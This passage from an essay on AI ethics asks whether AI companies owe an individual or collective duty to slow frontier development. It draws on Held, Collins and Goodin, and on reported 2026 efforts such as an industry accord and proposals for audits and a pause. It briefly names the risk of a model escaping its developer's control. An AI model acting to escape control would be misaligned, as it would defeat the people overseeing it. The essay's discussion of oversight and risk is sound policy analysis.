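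The figure of 0.1 points is also right only if the rival's model would take the place of the company's. That may be true of water systems, because a town buys only one. It may also be true if the danger is that criminals will learn to make a weapon, since a second model with the same information adds little. But a model might also escape its developer's control, and every new model carries that danger. If the rival will release its model either way and the two could fail independently, the combined risk is 1.89%, and by abstaining the company removes 0.99 points. A company therefore has less reason to assume that its release would take the place of its rivals' when it is more certain that they will carry on regardless.

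The company's choice may also affect what its rivals do. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too. If there is a one in five chance that the rival would hold back when the company does, the expected risk from the rival falls from 0.9% to 0.72%. Abstaining then removes 0.28 percentage points of risk, nearly three times as much as if the rival were certain to carry on.

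Amodei thinks Anthropic's influence is mostly good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. To justify a release that adds one percentage point of risk, Anthropic's example would have to lower everyone else's risk by at least as much, and nobody has measured whether it does. Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for staying at the front.

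Replaceability matters less to someone who thinks each agent's first duty is to avoid its own wrongdoing. In a well-known 1973 example from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, an unemployed chemist named George can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a keener chemist will get the job and work faster. Williams thought a utilitarian would tell George to take the job, and would overlook how much it matters that George himself would be doing the work.

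Williams was concerned with George's integrity, and on List's view a company has no life of its own that such work could spoil. But a similar argument starts from the victim. If a woman's water makes her ill in 2126, she has a complaint against the company that recklessly sold the system, even if another company would have sold something nearly as bad. On this view the company has to justify the full 1%, and the rival has to answer for its own 0.9%.

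This has limits. Suppose the rival's model would add a 20% risk, and a company could prevent this by releasing its own model, which would add 1%. If it refused, it would be putting its own innocence ahead of other people's safety. Many non-consequentialists accept that a difference this large can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. But they would want good evidence for the 20% figure, and a company that stands to earn billions from the release is a poor judge of how dangerous its competitors are.

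If the rival reasons in the same way, the result should trouble both sides. Each company may be right to think that its own restraint would remove a tenth of a point, but if both held back and nobody replaced them, they would remove the full point.

### Can an industry owe something together?

AI developers are an unorganised group, so it isn't clear that a duty to slow down would fall on the industry as a whole rather than on each company separately.

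The American philosopher Virginia Held took up this problem in 1970, in "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?". In one of her examples, strangers in a subway car watch one passenger attack another. They could easily stop him together, and any reasonable person can see that they should. Held thinks the strangers can be collectively to blame if they do nothing. In another example, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They need to work together to free him but disagree about how, and he dies. Because the right method wasn't obvious, Held doesn't blame them for failing to use it. But she thinks they may be to blame for failing to turn themselves into a group that could choose a method.

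AI developers are more like the passers-by at the collapsed building. Reasonable people disagree about whether developers should delay by six weeks or two years, and about which models a delay should cover. On Held's account, that disagreement doesn't excuse the developers, because they ought first to set up a way of settling it. They have also had years to do so, rather than the minutes the passers-by had.

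De Haan would not accept that the collection itself bears the blame, because he denies that groups with only a shared purpose can have duties. He thinks that when we say such a group ought to do something, we mean its members have shared duties, which are individual duties that depend on each other. Each company must slow down if the others do.

These conditional duties leave the same loophole as Parfit's rule that each should contribute if enough others will. If Alder and Birch are the only two developers and both release, neither has broken its duty. The political philosopher Robert Goodin suggested closing such loopholes by having each party announce "I will if you will". Once Alder and Birch have both said so, neither can use the other's unwillingness as an excuse.

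In 2013 Stephanie Collins proposed "collectivisation duties". She agrees that only organised groups can have duties of their own, but thinks that when people could prevent a serious harm by organising, each has a duty to take steps towards organising. If they succeed, the new group can take on the duty to prevent the harm. Alder might therefore have to propose a joint safety board, pay towards it and accept reasonable terms from Birch. If Alder does this and Birch still refuses everything, Alder has met this duty, though it must still justify the risks of its own models.

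In her work on joint duties, Schwenkenbecher goes beyond her argument about climate change, which concerned single firms. Suppose two walkers find a man under a fallen tree that neither can lift alone. Neither can have a duty to lift it by herself, but Schwenkenbecher thinks they can have that duty jointly, without becoming a new agent. Each must then do her part because of what they owe together. This fits the way people talk about such cases, and it explains why "I couldn't have lifted it alone" is not an adequate excuse. The idea is harder to apply to companies on two continents, which may not see the problem as one they share.

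These philosophers disagree about who would be to blame if the developers never organise. Held thinks it could be the developers as a group, while Collins and de Haan think it could only be each company that failed to do its part. But they largely agree on what a company should do if it hasn't yet tried to organise with the others.

### Attempts to organise in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

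The employees were taking the kind of step Collins has in mind, though they mostly asked someone else to do the organising. After July, no developer whose senior staff had signed the letter could use the excuse that nobody had thought of organising.

In the first part of his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei explained that limits on progress were harder because some forms of coordination raise legal problems and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing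 to hold back their products.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Still, the exchange about evaluators worked roughly as Goodin would hope, because one company went first in public and its main rival matched it the same day. No company did the same for a delay, which would have required a far greater sacrifice.

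On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet to develop common standards.

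According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company can therefore choose who checks its work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for rules for auditors as well, so that those who do the job properly don't lose business to those who don't.

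The signatories affirm that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This commits each company to due care over its own technology but doesn't address the risk the companies create together. If five developers kept the accord and each still released a model with an independent 1% risk, the combined risk would be 4.9%.

Amodei proposed a federal law on 30 November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that his proposals include independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google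 DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so these projects will make up some of the lost time.

### Those who reject a slowdown

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump turned down the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms of the later accord: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

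The case for pressing ahead is the replaceability argument applied to countries. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the world may face the same risks from a government that many Americans trust less. Amodei accepts part of this, and gives it as one reason why stopping AI development altogether would be "infeasible and undesirable". Alberto reports that the Chinese response called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold China back and keep it out of AI governance. China had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wants to keep limits on technology exports while asking for its cooperation. But if each country expects the other to carry on, they are in the same position as Alder and Birch, and their distrust doesn't show that an agreement they could both verify would be a bad one.

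David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies are asking for rules that smaller ones can't afford. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs, which a large developer can spread over one family of models but a firm with dozens of small custom models cannot. This is a good objection to applying the same audit to everybody. It is much weaker against the proposed pause, which would mainly delay the leading companies, including Anthropic. Legislators could also exempt small models, though some small models that people can download and modify may still be dangerous.

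Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Mowshowitz sees little benefit in other developers racing to match the safety practices Anthropic holds up as an example, because he considers even those "woefully inadequate". He has a point under the standard of adequate justification, because the best practice in the industry can still leave a risk that nobody could justify to the people who bear it.

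### Is there now a body that could decide?

An organised industry would need a decision-making procedure that its members accept, reliable information about what each member is doing, and some way to make members comply. The accord's six signatories have agreed to meet, but they have no rule for deciding how long to delay a dangerous model and no power over a company that ignores the others. An auditor who finds a serious fault at one developer reports it to a committee of that developer's own board. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, not a model developer, and no Chinese developer has signed.

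Trump's officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to check whether each company has kept its word, but they don't turn the six companies into a group that can make decisions.

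The US government is already such a group. It could set a limit, inspect the companies and punish violations, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay Congress had passed no law on the subject. US law also wouldn't bind developers in China. The US and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help them build trust but gives them no joint power to stop a release.

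So no body yet exists that could decide on an industry-wide slowdown and answer for its decision. By Held's standard, the companies can be blamed for this only as far as they could have done something about it, and competition law and an unwilling president have limited what they could do. But they can still ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint project. If it raised no objection, a developer could announce that it will hold back its next model for 90 days if the other four big American developers do the same, with evaluators inside each company to confirm it. If one refused, the developer that made the offer would have lost nothing, and the one that refused could no longer say that its rivals had left it no choice.
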